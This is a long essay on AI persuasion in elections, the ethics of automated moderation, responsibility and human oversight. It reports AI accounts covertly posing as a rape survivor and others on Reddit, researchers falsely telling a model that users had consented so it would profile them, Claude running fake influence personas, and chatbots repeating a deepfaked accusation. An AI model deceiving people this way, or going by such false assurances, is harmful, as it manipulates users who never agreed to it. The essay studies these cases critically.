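People can also judge badly even when they have every opportunity to reflect. For about four months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the forum's users didn't know they were part of an experiment. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

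For some replies, another model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had consented and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy, so even a model that cared about consent would have been misled. The researchers also said they had read every comment before posting it, so people approved the invented rape survivor's story.

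The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers said the work helped show how malicious groups might use AI, and that telling users would have made the test unrealistic. The concern about realism is serious, since paid volunteers may well behave differently. But the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users had come to discuss their opinions with people. OpenAI had already tested its models on old posts from the same forum by showing the models' replies to paid evaluators, which didn't require deceiving the forum's users.

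The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. In a draft, the researchers claimed that the AI changed users' minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, but they eventually decided not to publish the study. The comparison may be misleading because they didn't randomly assign users to human or AI replies, and the human figure included every casual remark on the forum.

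Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't tell their participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. But those participants had agreed to take part in research, were paid, and could end the conversation after the second exchange. Withholding one detail from them is much easier to defend than inventing a rape survivor to persuade people who never agreed to take part.

### What covert operations have achieved

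Governments and commercial operators already use AI for covert influence. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 false personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and chose when each persona should like, share or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

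Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes several more networks. A Russian network aimed AI-generated material at sub-Saharan Africa and presented it as grassroots news. A network in Pakistan used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos supporting the country's central government. An Iranian network created false experts, such as political scientists, and a second set of accounts to spread their posts. The network began to target English speakers in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed it in the last quarter of that year, before it had built a genuine audience.

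Meta makes that last claim only about the Iranian network. The reports also cover only operations that the companies caught, and the companies have an interest in showing that they did so early. Still, the reports suggest that producing text easily doesn't solve an operation's main problem, which is getting real people to pay attention. However many posts the Iranian network produced, it still had to persuade people to follow an unknown political scientist.

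A false story may not need a large following to spread if chatbots repeat it. In late October 2026, a video circulated in which a former student appeared to accuse James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that the clip was probably AI-altered and showed signs of a Russian campaign. When NewsGuard, a group that tracks disinformation, asked about the allegation, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it. AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, and the tools cited the fact-checks. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available during the first test.

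Even if the chatbots couldn't detect that the clip was false, they could have declined to repeat such a serious and poorly sourced accusation in the last days of a campaign.

### Why an experiment is not an election

Sceptics doubt that the effects in these studies would appear in a real campaign. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters can delete a text message and hear from the other side, whereas participants heard from one persuader at a time. And a three-point shift on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 3% of people changed their vote, since most may only have become slightly less certain.

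The number of people a campaign reaches can matter more than how strongly it persuades each of them. Suppose a district has a million voters. A campaign gets 1% of them to finish a conversation with its chatbot, and 3% of those switch from the rival candidate:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 300 votes.

A television advertisement reaches 60% of voters and makes only one in a thousand switch:

1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.001 = 600 votes.

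The chatbot is 30 times as persuasive per person as the advertisement but wins half as many votes. Its 300 votes could still decide a close race, because each one is also a vote lost by the other side, so the margin changes by 600. The campaign could also run both.

The sceptical reply is strong against predictions that AI will control elections, but weaker against the claim that it could sometimes matter. Hackenburg and colleagues cite press coverage and a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election as signs that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A company selling such a service has an incentive to call it a success, so independent tests in real campaigns would be much more informative.

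### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a chance to observe chatbots in ordinary use. In one survey reported by AFP, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. Most of the evidence concerns general chatbots that voters consulted themselves, not systems that campaigns built to persuade them.

The most common problem reported was factual error. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that tested seven major chatbots. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions about one time in three, Copilot one in four and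 ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had used a connection meant for software developers. The nonprofit replied that its comparison with the public website had produced similar results.

The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions, while a start-up called Forum AI reported at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. The two groups tested different models, so both figures could be right, and no single error rate describes "AI chatbots" in this election.

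In one of Forum AI's examples, Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the deadline was a week earlier. This was a recognition failure, like Apple's false news alert. But a careful adviser who wasn't certain of the date would have sent the voter to the election office.

Researchers at Princeton University examined political slant in the answers ChatGPT gives people on their own accounts. *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) presents preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users before the election and 167 after it, in five states with close Senate races. Each participant asked ChatGPT the same questions twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two other models rated the slant of each answer without being given the memory setting.

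Before the election, answers given with memory on leaned slightly further towards the user's own side, by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). After the election, the difference was 0.08, which chance could plausibly explain. An effect this small is unlikely to change many votes. If it is real, though, it pushes people towards what they already believe, unlike campaigns that try to win over opponents.

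ChatGPT also chose a candidate more often after the election. Before the vote, participants asked questions such as whom they should vote for if they cared most about the cost of living, and ChatGPT explicitly recommended someone in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the vote, the researchers asked whom people should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%. Most of those matches were Democrats. Personal memory made no difference, with 17 recommendations in each memory setting.

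The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question caused the change. Either cause would suggest that the earlier restraint came more from a safeguard for upcoming votes than from a stable view about how to advise people. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards.

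Naming a candidate isn't obviously wrong. Someone who asks which candidate's childcare policy is closest to what they want may still be using their own judgement, and a friend who knew the policies would probably answer. But in one answer after the election, ChatGPT named Talarico as the closest match on corporate corruption in Texas, then gave a table of only his positions. The user couldn't compare him with his opponent or check the recommendation from that answer alone.

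## If the decision is right, does it matter how it was reached?

Suppose a woman is organising a march against a housing development. The evening before, she posts the route and starting time on a social network and adds the home address of the councillor who approved the project, "in case anyone wants to tell him what they think". The platform forbids users to publish a person's home address without permission, because strangers who turn up there can frighten or hurt a family. An automated system removes the post within a minute. The organiser gets a notice that she has broken the rules, with no further detail.

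The removal is correct. The system got the facts right, the rule is good, and a thoughtful editor would have taken the post down too. The councillor, who wants his address off the internet before midnight, has little reason to care whether a person or a program removed it. If only results matter, that settles the question. Several philosophers think the way a decision is reached matters too, although many of their arguments come from the debate about autonomous weapons and may not apply to a deleted post.

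### Judgement and the right reasons

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgement. He thought there were tasks people should not give to computers even if computers could do them.

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a more precise argument about weapons that select their own targets. They argued that a machine can't exercise moral judgement because somebody would first have to be able to write that judgement down as a complete list of rules, and nobody can. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out their premises.

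They support the claim that nobody can write the list by citing philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. The ban on home addresses has this problem. The councillor may run his public office from his front room, or he may have printed the address on his own election leaflets. The platform can add an exception for leaflets, but then it needs an exception to that exception for leaflets that are ten years old.

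The premise about how machines work is the weak one. Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers can't put into rules. Zhu and Lazar recall that until recently, many people expected moral understanding to require either a moral theory written in by programmers or a method of moral learning that nobody had yet discovered. LLMs acquired at least some moral reasoning without either, through training on vast amounts of text and then on human feedback. The argument fits some human moderators better than it fits LLMs, because they do work from explicit rules, like the TikTok moderator who answered yes-or-no questions about a fight.

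Véliz (2021) points out in *Moral zombies* that instructions can only stand in for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. A learned system can also pick up a bad substitute, such as treating every street name with a number as a threat. But only tests of moral competence can show whether a particular system has done this, so this possibility doesn't justify a conclusion about all machines.

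Purves and colleagues also argued that some decisions are so serious that whoever makes them must act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. If machines have no beliefs or desires, it is wrong to leave those decisions to them, even if they could decide as well as a person.

To see the appeal of this, imagine a human moderator who deletes the organiser's post because he despises protesters. He was right to delete the post, but most of us would want him removed. One reason is that he will probably delete other protesters' posts that break no rule. Tests could reveal the same problem in a machine. The other reason is that he treated the organiser with contempt, and on that count a machine may have the advantage. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that the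 argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the same concern would favour the machines.

Insisting on good motives can also do too much harm. The blog post compares a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral reasons and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the 150 extra mistakes to the victims' families by saying that the soldier meant well.

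Another reply is that the right reasons may be those of the people behind the system. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether a weapon's behaviour might express the reasons of the commanders who deployed it. Similarly, the platform's policy staff banned home addresses to protect families, so there was a good reason for the removal even if the software didn't act on one.

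The view that a decision must be made for the right reasons is most plausible when the decision also judges a person, as when a court sentences someone or a platform accuses a user of child abuse. Deleting a post rarely does this. For the organiser, the system's "reasons" matter mainly because they help predict how it will treat her next post.

### A system that feels nothing

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity or betray their friends without feeling anything, and argues that they couldn't be moral agents. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and is accountable for what it does. This requires understanding harm, and in her view only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can understand it. She concludes that algorithms aren't moral agents, because they feel nothing.

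If someone tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, it will move. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given, since it has never felt pain. She doesn't think greater intelligence would help. Psychopaths can be very intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they feel no remorse.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If a moderator told the organiser, "Somebody posted my address once, and I had to send my children away for a month," it might change how she saw her own post with the councillor's address. An LLM could write the same sentence, but it would be false because an LLM has no home or children.

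Véliz's 2021 claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, has dated. Today the organiser could tell an LLM that the councillor prints this address on his leaflets, and it might well reverse its decision. Véliz could answer that the model has only processed another input. But then the disagreement is about what happens inside the model, because its behaviour no longer settles whether it can be persuaded. She also accepts that she can't prove algorithms have no experiences, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they do.

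In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define an agent without reference to feelings. Their definition depends on what an observer can detect at a chosen "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features the observer decides to look at. An agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a prompt, and can change the rules that govern how its state changes. A moderation system that checks each upload, rescans old posts overnight and adjusts itself to new labels would qualify.

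Morality then becomes a threshold on those features. If the threshold is that no home address stays up for more than an hour, a system is morally good if it always meets it and evil if it ever misses it. This definition doesn't require free will or emotion, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies that the choice of level matters a great deal. Users may see an independent agent, but its designer can see the table of instructions that controls it. The paper holds that a system that can't modify this table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Véliz goes further, arguing that being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions, so there can't be a moral agent that nobody can hold responsible.

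Floridi and Sanders can define the term as they like, but they deliberately separate morality from responsibility, so their definition leaves the organiser with no one to complain to. Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" is more useful. It describes a system that pursues goals with some independence, within limits that people set, without implying that the system is morally responsible.

Véliz's argument is weak as an objection to the removal itself. Nobody objects to a smoke alarm on the grounds that it doesn't care about fires. The argument is much stronger as a warning against blaming the system. She argues that locking up a robot would punish nobody, and that treating it as the culprit would let the people who designed and deployed it escape blame.

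### Who answers for the decision?

Matthias begins with the idea that responsibility requires control. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. This test is fairly easy to apply to ordinary products. A man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

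A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody using the building chose it. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine's behaviour to take responsibility for it.

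When a removal is correct, there is nothing to blame anyone for, so the responsibility gap may seem harmless. Skerker and colleagues describe a similar reply to Robert Sparrow's argument that it is wrong to fight with weapons when nobody can justly be held responsible for their killings. According to that reply, if such a weapon never made a mistake, it would be a mystery why it mattered that nobody could answer for one.

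But nobody knows in advance that a system will always be right, and responsibility involves more than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns the duty to prevent harm. Nobody is culpable for the correct removal, but the organiser may still find that no one at the platform can explain it. Each engineer may assume that a colleague is checking whether the system has started deleting election leaflets.

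When an automated system goes wrong, the blame often falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the nearest human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the operator protects the technology by taking the blame for things they could barely control.

Suppose the address had been the councillor's public office, so the removal was a mistake. A contractor had clicked "confirm" on the system's recommendation. She handled 600 recommendations that day, and had 48 seconds for this one and no way to look up the address. The platform apologises for "an error by one of our reviewers" and ends her contract, but it doesn't change the system or the quota.

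The best objection to Matthias is that the organisation that deployed the system remains answerable. The platform chose a system whose individual removals it couldn't predict, set the threshold, decided how much testing was enough, and could have switched the system off. We already hold employers liable for much of what their staff do, although no employer can foresee every act. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. A platform usually does have alternatives, such as holding some removals for a person to check.

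This objection defeats the claim that nobody could be responsible. In practice, responsibility is often spread across too many people. The model's developer, the engineers who set the threshold, the staff who wrote the rule and the contractor who clicked "confirm" all contributed, and each can blame the others. A company can prevent this by naming in advance who answers for each part of the system, provided that person has the power to change that part.

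### Who is entitled to decide?

Suppose a shopkeeper catches a thief and locks him in the cellar for three months, the same sentence a court would have given. The punishment is right, but the shopkeeper has still wronged the thief, who had no chance to answer the charge before anyone with the authority to judge it. The shopkeeper lacks legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind other people, which is different from the skill to make them well.

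A large platform has power over what people can tell each other in public. Anyone with that kind of power needs some entitlement to use it, and owes the people subject to it reasons they can understand and contest. A correct decision doesn't provide either of these, so the platform can wrong the organiser by the way it removes a post, even if the post deserved removal.

The march is twelve hours away, and she doesn't know whether the problem was the route, the starting time or the address. She guesses it was the route, reposts the rest, including the address, and loses her account. If the notice had identified the address, she could have removed it and reposted the route within five minutes. She could also have challenged the reason, perhaps by showing that the councillor advertises the address himself. And if the developer's supporters published her address a week later, she could have insisted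 that the platform apply the same reason to their post.

The complaint would be the same if a human moderator had sent the notice, or if a machine with perfect moral judgement had made the decision. Even if the machine had correctly predicted that she would regret the post by morning, she would still face a verdict she couldn't examine, from a system nobody had authorised to judge her.

Platforms can object that they are private companies, that users agree to their terms, and that a newspaper doesn't have to justify itself to everyone whose letter it rejects. This is a good answer for a small forum about model trains, but a much weaker one for a platform where the organiser has 20,000 followers, because she can't take them with her if she leaves.

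Explanations also cost money and can help spammers avoid detection. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users specific reasons for removing a post and to disclose any use of automation, but it exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. Reasons help the organiser much less if nobody will consider her appeal.

### Whose morality would a perfect machine apply?

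Almost everyone can accept a ban on publishing home addresses. Suppose instead that the organiser had invited people to a silent vigil on the public pavement outside the councillor's house, without giving the address. Decent, well-informed people disagree about this case. Some think officials must tolerate peaceful protest wherever they are, while others think a family's home should be off limits. An excellent machine might describe both positions better than their supporters do, but the platform would still have to either leave the post up or remove it.

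AI companies already write principles for such disagreements. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec". Both describe at length how the models should behave, and the companies use them in training. Anthropic's 2023 version drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

Both companies want their models to be even-handed on contested political questions. A chatbot can do this by presenting two views without choosing between them, but a moderation system has to decide whether a post stays up. Somebody also has to decide which questions are contested, and the Los Angeles Times's tool got this wrong when it treated the Ku Klux Klan as one of them.

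If the platform uses one of these models, both the platform's policy and whatever the model's developer trained it to value affect the organiser's post. She has a contract with the platform but none with the developer, and she may not know who the developer is. If the developer has made the model especially cautious about harassment, the model may classify the vigil as "intimidating" an official, although the platform's staff meant only threats when they banned intimidation. If several platforms use the same model, she may get the same result on all of them.

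Published principles have an advantage over moderators' unwritten habits because anyone can read and criticise them. Companies can also ask the public to help write them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. This drew on a wider range of views than those of Anthropic's own staff, but Americans can't speak for users in other countries, and Anthropic remained free to ignore the result.

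A vote wouldn't settle the matter on its own, since a majority may want to silence a minority's vigils. Democracies deal with this by giving disputed questions to legislatures, which voters can replace and which must act within limits that courts enforce. A company can write wiser principles than a legislature would, but the people who live under them can't vote the company out.

### What a better model would change

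Some of the objections to the organiser's removal would be weaker if the platform used a model that took every relevant fact into account, reached the same verdict however staff worded the policy, and gave accurate explanations of its decisions.

| Objection | Would this model meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system can't exercise moral judgement. | Yes, as far as anyone could tell from its decisions. This objection concerns the limits of present models. |
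| The system feels nothing, so it can't act for moral reasons. | Not through better decisions alone. The answer depends on whether the model has experiences and whether moral reasons require them. |
| Nobody answers for the decision. | Only in part. There would be fewer mistakes and better explanations, but the company would still have to answer for using the model. |
| Nobody entitled the system to decide. | No. Entitlement has to come from the people subject to the decision, or from institutions they accept. |

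If the model turned out to have experiences, Véliz's main reason for denying that it is a moral agent would no longer apply. The company might then try to blame the model, as it blamed the contractor. But the model would still have no right to rule on the vigil, just as the wisest person in town has no right to pass sentence until someone appoints her as a judge.

The platform could resolve the organiser's most practical complaint without a better model. The system had to find the address in her post to enforce the rule, so the platform could have quoted it in the notice.

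## When does human oversight improve the result?

Whether human oversight improves the result depends on when the person gets involved, what they know at that point and what they have the power to change. A company can say it keeps "a human in the loop" if a contractor clicks "confirm" on 600 recommendations a day, or if an engineer decides how certain the system must be before it acts. The contractor may prevent almost no mistakes, while the engineer may prevent thousands with one decision.

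### Five places for a person

The most cautious arrangement is to require a person's approval before the system acts. An editor who reads the report of the fatal fire before it goes online can hold it back or remove an unchecked claim. A newspaper can usually wait for this. A platform can't have a person approve the removal of every piece of spam, but it can wait for approval before it bans someone for child abuse. However, people can only approve or reject what the system proposes to do, so if it ignores a threat, nobody is asked to review it.

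Alternatively, the system can handle most cases alone and refer the rest to human reviewers. It could refer the ambiguous post about Mill Road, for example, because a score of 0.6 indicates uncertainty. But referring only uncertain cases misses mistakes made with high confidence. Copies of the Colombian police cartoon matched an entry in Meta's bank, so a system that referred only doubtful matches would have removed them all. Platforms can therefore also refer cases based on what is at stake, as Meta's cross-check programme does for certain accounts.

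An appeal lets the affected person supply context the system lacked. The shopkeeper can explain that she was telling her neighbours to close early. But appeals only work if someone knows about the error and has a reason to complain. A voter who is texted a false figure about the maternity ward probably doesn't know it is false.

In a sampled audit, people check a random selection of decisions, including decisions to do nothing. The audit usually comes too late to help the people affected by those decisions, but it can reveal that a system keeps removing a harmless phrase used by one community, or that a campaign's chatbot makes up a figure in one conversation out of ten.

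Finally, people can control the rules and thresholds. This is the main remedy for rule failures, because reviewers in the other arrangements normally have to apply the existing rules. Microsoft used this kind of control when it switched off automated polls on news articles.

| Arrangement | Failures it can catch | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Recognition and judgement | News stories, campaign leaflets, bans that accuse someone of a crime |
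| Referral of selected cases | Recognition and judgement, if the system selects the right cases | Removals that depend on context |
| Appeal afterwards | Any failure the affected person notices, including process failures | Removals and account bans |
| Sampled audit | Repeated failures of any kind | Removals in bulk, chatbot conversations with voters |
| Control of rules and thresholds | Rule failures, and repeats of known errors | All three uses |

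Live conversations with voters are the hardest to oversee. If a chatbot sends six replies to each of 10,000 voters, and a volunteer needs a minute to approve each one, the campaign needs about 1,000 hours of volunteer time. With that much work involved, the volunteers might as well write the messages themselves. A more realistic plan is to limit the chatbot to claims that staff have already checked, read a sample of conversations every day, and stop the system if it makes any other claims.

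### What happens when people check a machine

Policies often assume that a person with the power to overrule an algorithm will catch its mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 of these policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that staff could disagree with the algorithm, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from existing research that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use, and shift responsibility from the agency that chose the algorithm to the employee who works with it.

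He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit both claims to public review. A platform could similarly test its reviewers on known errors before relying on them.

Experiments on automation bias support much of Green's pessimism. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

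Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

People also tend to overlook things that rarely occur. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for an object in cluttered pictures, the volunteers missed it 7% of the time if half the pictures contained it, but 30% of the time if only one in a hundred did. This makes a system that rarely makes mistakes hard to supervise, because a moderator who has confirmed 200 correct removals in a row is more likely to miss a wrong one.

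*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, tested a task closer to moderation, labelling texts for which several answers were defensible. The 410 participants made more than 7,000 decisions, and some of them saw an LLM's suggestions first. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and changed the labels they chose. The LLM also scored higher when the researchers graded it against those labels. A platform that shows auditors the system's verdict before they decide will therefore probably overestimate the system's precision. It can avoid this by hiding the verdict until they have decided.

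Other evidence supports human review. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For a time, a technical fault caused a risk-scoring tool to give some families the wrong score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could consider the caller's account and other records, whereas a moderator often has only the post.

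*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. If Meta is right that LLMs now make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, having a reviewer second-guess every decision could make the results worse. It could still make sense to send reviewers the cases where people do better, such as a pun in Polish that the model misses.

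None of these studies observed professional moderators or editors at their normal work, so the percentages don't apply directly to that work. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that having a reviewer will fix a system's errors.

### How many errors can reviewers fix?

Suppose a platform makes 10 million moderation decisions a day, 5% of them wrong, and refers 2% to people. That makes 500,000 errors and 200,000 referrals. A reviewer who spends a minute on each case and works six hours gets through 360, so the platform needs

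200,000 / 360 ≈ 556 reviewers

on duty every day. Suppose the referred cases contain 20% of the errors, or 100,000, and reviewers correct 60% of those. They fix 60,000 errors, or 12% of the total, and 440,000 remain.

Reviewers also reverse some correct decisions. If they reverse 5% of the 100,000 correct decisions they receive, they create 5,000 new errors, and the net gain falls to 55,000.

We can work out when review does more good than harm. Let q be the share of referred decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and r the share of right decisions that they wrongly reverse. If all errors are equally bad, review helps when

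qc > (1 − q)r,

which is the same as

q > r/(c + r).

If reviewers correct 60% of wrong decisions (c) and wrongly reverse 5% of right ones (r), review improves the result only when more than about 7.7% of the referred decisions are wrong. In the example, half of them are, so review helps a good deal. But if the platform chose its 200,000 cases at random, only 5% would be wrong. The same 556 reviewers would then fix 6,000 errors and create 9,500, a net increase of 3,500.

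With better selection, the 200,000 referrals contain more of the errors, for example 30% of all errors instead of 20%. Appeals can then catch some of the errors that referral misses. Suppose half of the remaining errors are wrongful removals, 30% of the people affected appeal, and an equal number of people appeal correct removals. Suppose also that reviewers spend two minutes on each appeal. Because users can now explain themselves, reviewers correct 80% of the wrongful removals that are appealed, but they also reverse 5% of the correct ones.

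| Arrangement | Errors left per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 500,000 | 0 |
| 2% of decisions, chosen at random | 503,500 | 556 |
| 2% referred, containing 20% of the errors | 445,000 | 556 |
| 2% referred, containing 30% of the errors | 412,500 | 556 |
| The same, with working appeals | About 366,000 | About 1,240 |

Better selection removes another 32,500 errors without extra reviewers, although it requires building a better selection system. Appeals remove about 46,000 more but need nearly 690 additional people. Almost three-quarters of the original errors still remain. These include nearly all the violations that the system left up, because the people who posted them won't appeal.

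Correcting the cause of an error can achieve much more than correcting errors one at a time. Suppose one mistaken entry in a matching bank produces 1% of the errors, or 5,000 a day. In the original arrangement, each reviewer fixes about 108 errors a day. An employee who deletes the entry therefore prevents as many errors each day as about 46 reviewers would fix, without any further work.

Auditors have to find the entry first. If they check 1,000 random decisions a day and spend five minutes on each, the platform needs about 14 auditors. They can estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But if only one decision in 200 concerns posts in Maltese, the sample will contain about five, far too few to show a problem. The platform would have to sample each language separately.

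### The Oversight Board's first case on an account ban

The need for better appeals was central to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026), its first ruling on a permanent ban instead of a single post. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice shown a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with Meta's decision.

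The Board was much less satisfied with how Meta had reached this result. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After a first internal review, it removed a post that called her a "whore", but it identified the bullseyes as threats only in a second review. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Earlier action might also have given the man who ran the account more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour.

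More than 750 people and groups sent comments that met the Board's conditions. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledged that such reports are anecdotal, and people satisfied with their treatment have little reason to write. Still, the comments resembled complaints Board members had received since 2020.

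Meta couldn't have a person approve every ban. Michael McConnell, a member of the Board, writes that the company disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for legitimate reasons (McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*). Checking one billion of them at a minute each would take about 7,600 people working six hours a day, every day of the year. A platform can reasonably reserve human review for accounts with a real history and for bans where a mistake would do the most damage.

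The Board similarly wants platforms to let users give written reasons when they appeal, prioritise human review in edge cases, and disclose automation's role in both the review and the penalty. It considers human review most important where a single violation can end an account. It also notes that an appeal is useless if the same automated process considers the same information again. SMEX adds that human reviewers shouldn't judge appeals against their own decisions, a rule the Board had already recommended in a 2025 case about Somaliland.

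The Board also found that Meta's staff lacked a clear framework for deciding when a threat justifies an immediate ban. Reviewers who follow very detailed instructions can miss signs of danger that the instructions don't mention, but if the instructions are vague, two reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same account. The Board asked for more detailed criteria that still leave room for context.

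Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board issued these as guiding principles rather than formal recommendations, which Meta must respond to within 60 days. Meta had promised before the ruling to implement the Board's decision, but the Board upheld the ban, so the promise didn't oblige the company to change its appeals.

A second reviewer bound by the same rule can't settle whether that rule is right. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a later case in which a person at Meta reviewed an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and a picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders but no other posts. Meta then disabled the account permanently. The Board will consider whether such profile details should be enough for a ban.

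### What European law requires

The European Union sets separate duties for moderation, news and political persuasion. For moderation, the main law is the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and more widely since February 2024. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints and not leave them entirely to automated systems.

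A platform may therefore let software remove a post without human involvement, but may not let software alone reject the user's appeal. If a user in the European Union had posted the Al-Shifa video, the automatic rejection of the appeal would have been hard to reconcile with this rule. The rule is less clear about how much a person must do. A platform might argue that a qualified manager who monitors an automated appeals system is supervising it, but most users would expect a person to look at their post.

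Enforcement is also uncertain. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* contains a question to the European Commission about how it enforces the ban on purely automated decisions about complaints. The question cites a report that proceedings often went more than 90 or 180 days without a decision. A right to human supervision is little help to someone organising a march for tomorrow if the supervisor takes six months to reach her complaint.

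Article 50(4) of the AI Act applies to news. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform people on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August 2026, despite delays to other parts of the Act.

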